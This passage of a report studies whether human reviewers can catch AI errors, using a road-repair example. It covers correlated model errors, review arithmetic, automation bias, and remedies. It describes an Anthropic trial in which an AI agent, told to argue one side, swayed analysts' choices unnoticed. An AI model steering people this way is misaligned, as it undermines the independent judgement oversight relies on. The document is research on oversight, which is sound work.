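Forecasts have the same weakness. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three leading models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, and gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If three forecasts have errors of the same size, averaging them reduces the typical error by only about 8% at a correlation of 0.77, compared with about 32% at 0.2. A road department that asks three models what Mill Street will cost therefore learns little more than it would from one.

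### Accuracy, diversity and outside evidence

The share of errors that two checks both miss depends on how accurate each one is as well as on how similar they are. If they miss m₁ and m₂ of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

joint misses = m₁m₂ + ρ × √[m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)]

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used this formula to study 15 models that judged whether claims were true. In one version of the test, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. For two checks that each miss 30%, that difference would lower joint misses from 16.6% to 14.5%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one check with one that misses 20% would lower them to 12.6%. In the study itself, pairing models from different families lowered the share of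 false claims that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' judgements, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

Comparing three or more checks in pairs doesn't show how many errors they all miss. In the earlier example with the gap in the records, the pairwise overlaps would be the same whether all three checks missed 12.5% of errors, 21%, or anything in between. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. To find out what its checks miss together, a department has to count the wrong recommendations that got past all of them.

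Reviewers can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave each model a claim and its opposite separately. A department could ask two models whether Mill Street is in worse condition than Canal Street, and then whether Canal Street is in worse condition than Mill Street. If both models say yes to both questions, they share an error. But the test won't detect a shared error if both models consistently name the wrong street.

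People are a more independent check than a second model. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found an error correlation of 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between two models from different companies. The people answered without seeing the AI's answer. For the road department, the most independent evidence comes from outside its own records, such as a site visit, a contractor's quote or the gas company's schedule of works. One of these may be more useful than several more calculations on the same data.

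### When the historical and bias checks disagree

Checks that use different evidence will sometimes contradict each other. Suppose district B used to get 15 of the 60 repairs because inspectors had under-recorded its damage. After the department reinspects every road and reruns the tool, B gets 32. Comparison with the past ten years would flag the new list as abnormal but not a list that repeated the old mistake. B's forecast costs could also lie above most of a reference class drawn mainly from district A, because roads that the city has neglected for years need deeper repairs.

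To decide which check to overrule, the reviewer can consider what the historical records show. Past bills are good evidence of what repairs cost, and a fairer list doesn't make repairs cheaper. If the forecasts for B are high, the reviewer should compare them with past repairs of equally worn roads and keep them high if those repairs cost as much. Past lists show only what the department chose, so the reviewer should set aside the comparison with them if independent evidence shows that the old selection was wrong.

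The new inspections can supply that evidence, and so can a study of how the old records were produced. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) found that New York neighbourhoods differ in how readily residents report problems to the city's 311 service. The differences tracked socioeconomic status and were larger than differences in the type of incident could explain. A repair history based on such reports would understate need in the neighbourhoods that report less. But if the new inspections show that B's roads are no worse than the old records suggested, the reviewer should ask why the tool now gives them priority.

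Other conflicts are about what the city wants, and more inspections won't resolve them. Oakland, California, divides its money for local streets by averaging each area's share of the street miles in poor condition and its share of the city's underserved residents. The California State Auditor's *Oakland Weights Its Distribution of Funding for Pavement Maintenance and Rehabilitation* (2024) reports that Central and East Oakland has 18% of the poor streets and 30% of the underserved residents, so it gets 24% of the money, or $40.8 million. The North Oakland Hills have 17% of the poor streets but only 3% of the underserved residents, and get $16.9 million. If the city went by road condition alone, the two areas would get about $31 million and $29 million.

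A reviewer who compared Oakland's list with road condition alone would flag it as biased against the hills. But the City of Oakland's *Paving FAQ* traces the priority to legislation, including a 2016 bond ordinance that makes social and geographic equity a criterion for projects. The reviewer should therefore check the list against the adopted formula, not personal opinion. The City of Oakland's *2019 3-Year Paving Plan Development Process* describes a survey of more than 300 people. Most thought the approach fair, but those who thought it unfair were more likely to have household incomes above $100,000. If a city has no adopted policy, the reviewer should send the conflict and the results of both checks to whoever can set one.

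### The arithmetic of review

Even when the checks are good, the person acting on them can make mistakes. Gaube and colleagues therefore expect effective oversight to reduce the risks from human intervention as well as those from the AI.

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 5% of them, or 50, are wrong. A reviewer with a detection rate of 40% catches 20 of these errors and leaves 30. If the reviewer's false override rate is 2%, the reviewer also wrongly changes 19 of the 950 correct recommendations. After the reviewer has read all 1,000 recommendations and made 39 overrides, the total number of errors has fallen from 50 to 49.

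Let p be the AI's error rate, d the detection rate and f the false override rate. Review removes p × d errors per recommendation and adds (1 − p) × f, so it lowers the number of errors only if:

p × d > (1 − p) × f

In other words, more than half of all overrides must be right. Equivalently, d/f must exceed (1 − p)/p, which rises quickly as the AI improves. In the last column below, the detection rate stays at 40% and the false override rate at 2%.

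| AI error rate | Errors per 1,000 without review | d/f must exceed | Errors per 1,000 with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 4 | 136 |
| 10% | 100 | 9 | 78 |
| 5% | 50 | 19 | 49 |
| 1% | 10 | 99 | about 26 |

At an error rate of 1%, this reviewer more than doubles the number of errors. To break even while catching 40% of errors, the reviewer could wrongly change no more than about 0.4% of correct recommendations. Even a reviewer who caught every error could wrongly change only about 1%. Detection rates are often low because people tend to follow the recommendation in front of them. A department can estimate its own rate by planting deliberately wrong recommendations, known as seeded errors.

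The formula assumes that the reviewer corrects every error they catch. In practice, a reviewer may see that a repair is wrong and replace it with another wrong one. If the reviewer corrected 80% of the errors caught in the example, 34 would remain and the total would be 53, more than without review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in US food-assistance payments, accounts for failed corrections. In it, reviewing flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to the study's target when reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors that the AI flagged, and 21 when they corrected all of them. Failed corrections also took up reviewers' time.

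Disagreement with the AI isn't a sufficient reason to override it. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article in a psychology magazine, gives the hypothetical example of a diagnostic tool that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%. If the doctors overrode the tool whenever they disagreed, accuracy would fall to 80%. The results from Shi and colleagues show the same problem with real judgements. Their AI answered 65.3% of 3,957 questions correctly. On 12.7% of all the questions, the majority of a group of three people was right and the AI was wrong, while on 15.5% the AI was right and the majority was wrong. Always following the majority would have lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. The researchers chose questions that are difficult for AI, so people would have even less to correct in easier work.

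### Unequal costs and the cost of review

Some errors matter far more than others. Let M be the average cost of a wrong recommendation that goes through, W the cost of a wrong override and k the cost of reviewing one recommendation. Review is then worthwhile if:

p × d × M > (1 − p) × f × W + k

Suppose a wrong recommendation costs the city $50,000 on average, because some of the roads it leaves out are dangerous, and a wrong override costs $5,000. With an AI error rate of 5% and the same reviewer, each review avoids $1,000 of harm and causes $95, so it is worth up to $905. At an error rate of 1%, review raises the total number of errors from 10 to about 26 per 1,000 recommendations, but each review is still worth up to $101 because the added errors cost much less than the ones it prevents. If both kinds of error cost $5,000, a review at the 5% error rate is worth only $5, which would hardly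 cover the reviewer's time.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) derives a similar threshold using time in minutes. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it loses 600 minutes later, checking saves time only when the AI's error rate is above 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. The model leaves out false overrides, which would raise the threshold. An organisation would need evidence of such a low error rate before relying on it. Lijo calculates that 352 checked drafts in a row without an error would give 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.85%.

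Lijo's model also implies that a better AI may save time without reducing the number of errors that get through. A reviewer who weighs time against risk will check less as the AI improves, and will stop checking once the AI is good enough. A reviewer who overestimates the AI's reliability can let more errors through. In a small experiment, Lijo told an AI reviewer that the drafts contained errors one-tenth as often as they did. It checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it had the true rate, and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs rather than none.

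### Whether people and AI together beat the better of the two

Experiments have compared people working with AI to people alone and, less often, to AI alone. The comparison with AI alone matters most at a checkpoint, because it shows whether adding a person improves on the AI's performance. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

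According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), combining people with AI improved performance by 0.46 standard deviations when the people were better at the task than the AI, and reduced it by 0.54 when the AI was better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses were in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains, and that studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect.

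That left open whether newer systems had solved the problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with studies of generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 54 experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better on its own, by 0.35 standard deviations, or 0.20 when eight outlying experiments were excluded. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This was an exploratory comparison across studies, so it can't establish that dividing the work caused the improvement.

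These averages cover many kinds of collaboration, and few of the experiments resemble a review that uses a simulator, a disparity test and a reference class. Participants in such experiments usually have no information that the AI lacks, whereas a road official with a site report does. Still, the evidence is a reason not to assume that adding a person will improve a tool that already performs better than the person.

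AI help can raise people's overall accuracy while making them worse at correcting the AI's errors. Shi and colleagues gave some participants three possible answers from the AI, each with a short rationale. On questions the AI got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with it. Having another model split each question into parts raised overall accuracy from 62.5% to 64.5%, but people again corrected far fewer of the AI's errors.

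### Reviewing everything or only selected cases

Review helps most where the AI is often wrong, so an organisation may do better by reviewing fewer cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations with 50 errors, suppose some signal picks out 200 recommendations that contain 35 of the errors. If the same reviewer checks only those 200, they catch 14 errors and add about three, so the total falls from 50 to about 39. Reviewing the other 800 as well would catch six more errors but add about 16, bringing the total back up to 49.

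*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on 1,918 sentences that people and an AI had checked for factual accuracy. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the human raters' majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time. The researchers used the human verdict only for the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. On those, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, so overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. It reached 91.3% when the raters also saw search results and quotations that the AI had found, but not its verdict. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences, which may slightly overstate the result, but a range of other cut-offs also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone.

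Later tests on more varied tasks found almost no gain. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right where the AI was wrong on just 8.9% of items, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which items these were. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and pairings. Even with the best selection rule for each, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the people or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate. Always choosing the right source would have raised accuracy from the AI's 65.3% to 78.0%, but the selection rules could not reliably identify which of the AI's errors people could correct.

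Selective review therefore depends on the quality of the signal, which can differ between tools with nearly the same accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's.

The road department can use the three checks, instead of the tool's confidence, to decide which recommendations go to the reviewer. It could send repairs with forecasts outside the usual range for their reference class, repairs that fail in the simulation, and requests near the cut-off in a district with an unexplained disparity. It should test this rule on past recommendations before relying on it. The disparity test still has to cover all 200 requests.

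Two other groups of cases need review even if nothing flags them. The first is cases where an error would do serious harm, such as a road beside a school with a possible sinkhole, because even a low error rate can justify the time. The second is a random sample of everything else. In the food-assistance simulation, when the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, reviewing flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the target, while also reviewing unflagged cases in the ordinary way brought 25. In the road department, a random sample would include some of the 140 requests that the tool passed over, and would show whether the rule for selecting cases was missing a whole kind of error.

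Some recommendations need checking, but not by a person. Tan argues that human review of every AI contribution is a cautious starting point but doesn't determine which kind of check suits each task. Software can confirm that a request isn't a duplicate and that the city owns the road, which leaves the reviewer more time for repairs that need judgement.

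## How reviewers judge with the AI's answer in view

At most checkpoints, the reviewer sees the AI's answer before starting to judge the case. If the AI is usually right, its answer is good evidence. But it can also lead the reviewer to neglect other evidence, and an observer who sees only the approval can't tell whether the reviewer considered it.

Suppose the tool rates the damage on Mill Street as minor, a photograph in the file shows a long crack, and the reviewer approves the rating anyway. There are several possible reasons:

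- The reviewer saw the crack but gave it too little weight because the software had rated the damage as minor. This is automation bias.
- The reviewer never opened the photograph, because the tool had been right for months and checking seemed unnecessary. Researchers call this complacency.
- The reviewer started from the tool's rating and adjusted it too little. This is anchoring, and it can happen with a figure from any source.
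- The reviewer gave the crack its proper weight and concluded that the tool was still more likely to be right. This is reasonable trust, even if the tool turns out to be wrong.

People can anchor on a first answer even when it comes from another person. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the prices influenced them as much as they influenced undergraduates. The students admitted being influenced, while most of the agents denied it and credited their professional judgement. When Greek teachers reviewed a wrong mark, their own marks also stayed some way from the correct one, even if they thought the wrong mark came from a colleague. Some errors that look like automation bias would therefore occur with any first answer,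 and telling reviewers to distrust computers wouldn't prevent them.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, says it is plausible that language models make automation bias more likely, because fluent text can sound more certain than it should. The review found no study that had tested this directly.

Whether a reviewer should trust the tool over their own judgment depends on how accurate each is. Suppose the tool is right about whether a road is severely damaged 95% of the time, a reviewer working from photographs is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The tool is right and the reviewer wrong in 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% of cases, and the reviewer is right and the tool wrong in 0.05 × 0.8 = 4%. The tool is therefore right in about 83% of their disagreements, so it is reasonable for the reviewer to defer to it. But if an engineer who is right 99%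 of the time inspects the road and contradicts the tool, the tool is right in only about 16% of such disagreements, and a reviewer who still sides with it is discounting strong evidence.

One wrong approval doesn't prove bias, so researchers look for a pattern, such as people doing worse with wrong advice than similar people do without it.

### When several answers are defensible

Studies of over-reliance usually count how often people accept wrong advice or override correct advice. As Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin point out in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, this assumes that each decision has a right answer. Many expert decisions do not have one. The road department could measure the benefit of a repair by the number of vehicles that use the road or by the number of households with no other route. Engineers could defend either measure, but the two would put different roads on the list. If the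 reviewer accepts the tool's measure, nobody can show that this was an error.

An experimenter can still test whether the reviewers' own judgement made any difference by having the AI favour each option at random. If reviewers decide for their own reasons, about as many will choose vehicles when the AI favours vehicles as when it favours households. The more closely their choices follow the AI's random recommendations, the less their own judgement determines the result.

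Following the AI may be sensible here too, since a reviewer with no strong view loses little by taking its suggestion. But the department may count the reviewer's approval as a second opinion when it only repeats the tool's recommendation. If ten cities buy the same tool, their reviewers may all agree only because they followed it.

### The Anthropic trial

Herdagdelen and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) summarised it in October. The participants were 50 analysts who specialise in causal inference, the use of statistics to estimate what an action caused. Each worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to estimate how much an advisory service had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative. They then recommended whether to extend the service to every farm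 or end it.

The task included four analytical decisions and the final recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Difference-in-differences | Levels adjustment |
| Farms to assess | Enrolled farms | All member farms |
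| Weighting | Each farm counts equally | Farms count by production |
| Recommendation | Extend the service | End the service |

Difference-in-differences compares how much the enrolled farms changed with how much the others did. Levels adjustment compares the farms' results directly, after allowing for other differences between them. Without the participants' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each participant and each decision. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

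On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. Without any influence, the figure would have been about 50%, because a coin flip decided which option the agent favoured. Herdagdelen and colleagues also report that participants chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. The two figures are consistent. If the agent's preference determined 72% of the decisions, and participants matched it by chance in half of the other 28%, they would agree with the agent 72 + 14 = 86% of the time. This assumes that nobody chose an option just because the agent opposed it.

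In 77% of the decisions, the agent gave its view before the participant had taken a position. In 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Much of the agreement may therefore be anchoring or simple delegation. But participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent argued against it, 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed with them. The agent influenced participants without making false claims, by "making the case for only one option" (the paper, quoted by KIberblick). It seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other.

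Experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. But the trial had only 50 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between more and less experienced analysts.

Participants' own accounts showed little of this influence. Most remembered their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. They may still have been aware of its influence, because a person can adopt a good argument and give it as a reason without crediting the source. But a reviewer's written reasons at a checkpoint are weaker evidence of independent thought, since they may be the tool's.

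#### The final recommendation

The agent's preference had a smaller and less certain effect on the final recommendation. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend an option if the agent favoured it (p = 0.069). If the preference had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time. The agent may also have led some people to recommend a policy that their own estimate did not support, but that 23-point difference could plausibly be due to chance too (p = 0.110).

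The agent could also influence the recommendation indirectly, through the four earlier decisions. The cooperative's board would extend the service only for a productivity gain of about 3–4%, and the choice of measure, method, farms and weighting could put the estimate above or below that figure. The agent's assigned preferences on those four decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdagdelen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the 86%. It suggests that a checkpoint only at the end comes too late. For example, a road official may feel free to reject the list of 60 but may already have accepted the measure of benefit that produced it.

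#### Quality and limits

Reviewers' independence has to be weighed against the quality of their work. Another 11 analysts did the task without the agent. Six of their analyses (55%) had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% for analysts who used it, and they took a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. The researchers did not assign people to this group at random, so the two groups may have differed in skill or motivation. With only 11 analyses, the result is also compatible with a true rate of serious flaws anywhere from about 23% to 83%. Still, the comparison is a reason not to take the AI away from reviewers altogether to protect their independence.

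The trial has other limits. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. They used one task with artificial data, and the participants knew the statistical methods but not farming. Nearly a third had at most two years of analysis experience. The researchers also instructed the agent to favour a side, unlike an ordinary agent. But when they ran it without those instructions, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Ordinary agents therefore seem to favour certain options too, though they may argue for them less.

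### Trials with known right answers

In medicine, researchers can knowingly give doctors wrong advice. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

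Graders scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given the flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, but the second group received flawed advice on only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted gap on the cases with flawed advice was about 23 points.

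Automation bias may not explain all of that gap. The comparison group had correct advice on every case, so the gap could partly reflect the lack of good advice in the other group, not just the effect of bad advice. A third group without AI would have separated the two effects. Every participant had the training, so the trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable but not whether training makes them less so.

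*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that found much larger effects. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
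|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of these mammograms correctly, although they could see the images. Some trust in the AI was reasonable after ten correct suggestions.

An AI's classification can also affect how people interpret later evidence. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) reports two experiments by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues. Doctors saw an AI classify patients with a fictitious disease as highly or less sensitive to a treatment, and then saw how the patients fared. In one experiment, the treatment worked moderately well in both groups, but doctors judged it highly effective for the patients classed as highly sensitive. In the other,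 doctors failed to notice that the treatment was useless, even though patients recovered just as often without it. If the road tool labels some streets "high benefit", a reviewer looking back at last year's repairs on those streets may see a benefit whether or not it exists.

### Whether expertise protects reviewers

Experience helped the radiologists in Dratsch's study only partly. It seemed to help more in an August 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, summarised in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning. Wrong advice with a convincing explanation did not lower the physicians' accuracy, but medical students deferred to it noticeably more. The lead author, Orson Xu, suggests that experts can test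 an explanation against what they already know, whereas less experienced people may treat the explanation itself as evidence.

Skill protected physicians less when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own judgement. They deferred to it more, especially when it came with an explanation. In another case The Transmitter mentions, the six most skilled of 50 professional mammogram readers became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid.

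The way experts work, as well as what they know, may help protect them from an AI's mistakes. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports on 20 professionals who thought aloud while doing a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. People who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often left parts unfinished so that they could break the problem up and examine what the agent had produced. At a checkpoint, an expert who has to approve all 60 repairs by Friday can't leave part of the work unfinished in this way.

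### Deciding first

One possible remedy is to have reviewers record a judgement before they see the AI's, which this report calls deciding first. Buçinca and colleagues tested it together with two other ways of making people think before following an AI, and found that these methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. But deciding first did not help in a study of heart-sound diagnosis.

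Other results are also mixed. The *Nature Medicine* study supports deciding before seeing the AI's answer, since people deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer first. But in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, everyone decided first, yet people who used a chat assistant usually abandoned a correct first answer when the AI was wrong.

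Buçinca and colleagues measured over-reliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong, while Everett's trial measured overall diagnostic performance. If deciding first makes people less willing to follow any advice, it will improve their results when the AI is wrong and worsen them when it is right. Overall accuracy may then hardly change even though over-reliance has fallen.

Deciding first gives the reviewer something to compare with the AI's answer, but that comparison is worth little if the first answer was a guess. Heart sounds are hard to classify by ear, which may be why the procedure failed there. Recording a first judgement preserves it for others to see, but the reviewer may still abandon it after seeing the AI's answer. The analysts in the Anthropic trial often gave up a position they had already taken, and the chat assistant in the loan experiment gave people fluent arguments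 for changing their minds.

### Accuracy cues and a traffic light

A second remedy tells reviewers how reliable the advice is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. They evaluated six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a green, amber or red light for each case. The rating was the average of three scores from language models of different families. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

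Physicians were given the general accuracy figure and the light together, so the trial can't show which of them helped. The light is the more likely cause, because it indicated which recommendations to doubt. An average accuracy of 90%, for instance, doesn't show which one in ten is wrong.

But the light may work less well outside the trial. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the three other models had no particular reason to make the same ones. The comparisons of hundreds of models showed that when a language model makes its own mistake, other models often share it. The light would then be green for a wrong recommendation, and a reviewer might trust that recommendation more than they would have without the light. The road department could reduce this danger by basing its warning on outside evidence, such as a new site report that contradicts the tool's severity rating.

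### Explanations and effort

Explanations can help or harm, depending on who reads them and whether the AI is right. In the *Nature Medicine* study, language-model explanations raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. If both figures are percentage points, explanations raise average accuracy when the AI is right more than about 62% of the time (21 / (13 + 21)). Most useful tools would be right more often than that, so average accuracy could rise even while reviewers catch fewer of the AI's errors.

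Doctors' results also vary. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI advice reduced clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *AI Consilium* also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors. The primary care physicians in the *Nature Medicine* study did better. The difference probably depends on whether the reader can check the explanation against something else, as with the wall on a map in the earlier maze experiment.

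Requiring extra work for each correction can lead reviewers to correct an AI less often. In an annotation experiment with 2,784 participants, those who had to supply the right answer whenever they marked an AI suggestion as wrong made fewer corrections. They could avoid the extra work by accepting the suggestion. Many organisations similarly let reviewers approve a recommendation with a button but require them to fill in a form to override it. Deciding first also takes effort, but reviewers do that work on every case, whatever the AI recommends.

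A warning based on independent evidence has the strongest case of these remedies, because it gives the reviewer a reason to doubt a particular recommendation. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer takes more time per case, and the reviewer needs something to base a first judgement on. Explanations are the weakest protection, since they come from the system whose errors the reviewer has to find.

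The road department can combine the first two. Before opening the tool's forecast for Mill Street, the reviewer could write down a range from the reference class, so that the first judgement is more than a guess. The department could choose its measure of benefit before it runs the tool, so that the tool's recommendation can't influence that choice. For other choices without a right answer, the reviewer could ask the tool for the best argument on each side, as Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest. The form should require a short reason for approving as well as for overriding. None of these experiments tested the whole combination.

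### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake and fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed up to six written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access may have gained so little because they rejected the model's advice or asked it poor questions.

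A trial of AI for diagnosing lung disease from tissue samples gives clearer evidence, because every pathologist saw the AI's prediction. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) covers 5,264 diagnoses made with the AI's help. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of them, or 2.3%. The pathologists kept a correct initial diagnosis 4,327 times and corrected a wrong one 477 times, so 460 of their final diagnoses were wrong. At most 120 of these errors could have come from following a wrong prediction, so the pathologists made at least 340 errors after seeing the right answer. If they had always accepted the AI's prediction, they would have been right 97.7% of the time instead of 91.3%.

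That shows rejecting good advice can be the larger problem when an AI is usually right, but automatic agreement still isn't a good policy, since it would catch none of the 120 errors. The same group of doctors can also make both kinds of mistake. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians trusted a wrong output from one reasoning model in 67 cases and distrusted a correct one in 37. The combined number of mistakes was lower with a system that used tools in ways the physicians could verify.

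A remedy for automation bias can therefore increase the total number of errors. The reviewer in the earlier arithmetic catches 40% of wrong recommendations and wrongly changes 2% of correct ones. A warning to be more sceptical might raise those rates to 60% and 4%. If the AI is wrong in half of 1,000 cases, total errors would then fall from 310 to 220. If it is wrong in 5% of them, total errors would rise from 49 to 58. In both physician trials with planted errors, the advice was wrong in half the cases, so a remedy that worked there could still increase total errors at a checkpoint where the AI is rarely wrong.

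### What laboratory studies can't show about routine work

The high share of wrong advice also makes it hard to predict how often reviewers would miss errors at work. People who see three bad recommendations in an hour may become suspicious, but if they saw only one a month, they might stop looking for errors. Alternatively, reviewers at work might learn from experience where the tool tends to fail, which nobody can do in six cases without feedback. The experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

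Most of the cases are also artificial. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* observes that most randomised trials have used fixed written cases rather than consultations in which the doctor is still gathering information. Participants can't learn more than the written case tells them, whereas a road official can telephone the district engineer. That may make errors easier to catch at work than in an experiment, provided the official has a reason to call. Viñas and colleagues likewise accept that the effect they found may be weaker in specialities where doctors constantly adjust the treatment.

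Real tools also change. A new version may be worse at one kind of road, or the city's data may slowly go out of date, while reviewers trust the tool as much as before. Trials with one fixed error rate can't measure how quickly people notice such changes. Researchers have begun to vary the quality of the advice. For example, a November 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* degraded an AI in steps while 48 physicians used it. But a decline within one experiment is much faster than one spread over a year of road repairs.

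Participants in an experiment also look at the advice because that is their task, but people at work may not look at it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a hospital trial in which emergency doctors used an accurate AI less and less as their shifts went on.

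## Time, workload and authority in working organisations

The emergency doctors who used an accurate AI tool less as their shifts went on may simply have been tired or busy. Even a reviewer who is willing and able to find errors needs enough time for each case, the authority to reject a recommendation without being penalised, and information that the AI did not select.

An organisation can take away reviewers' time or authority without changing its rules. Reviewers have less time per case when the AI makes more recommendations and the number of reviewers stays the same. A loss of authority is harder to observe. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) defines human intervention as requiring both the competence and the authority to change an output, but a reviewer can formally have that authority and still be afraid to use it. For example, approving is the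 safe choice for a reviewer whose supervisor asks about every override and never about an approval.

Reviewers see less information when the AI prepares the material for the decision. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an article by the company executive Tony Bader, gives the example of a procurement director who approves a supplier from a ranked list. The director makes the final choice, but the system has already ranked the suppliers and selected which facts to summarise. The road department's reviewer would be in the same position with 60 summaries written by the tool and no photographs or inspectors' notes.

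### How many cases one person can review

Suppose the city extends its road tool to every kind of maintenance request, from streetlights to blocked drains, and it makes 400 recommendations a day. If a proper review takes six minutes, the department needs 400 × 6 = 2,400 minutes, or 40 reviewer-hours, each day. That is five people working eight hours without a break. If the department has only eight reviewer-hours a day, reviewers have 72 seconds for each recommendation.

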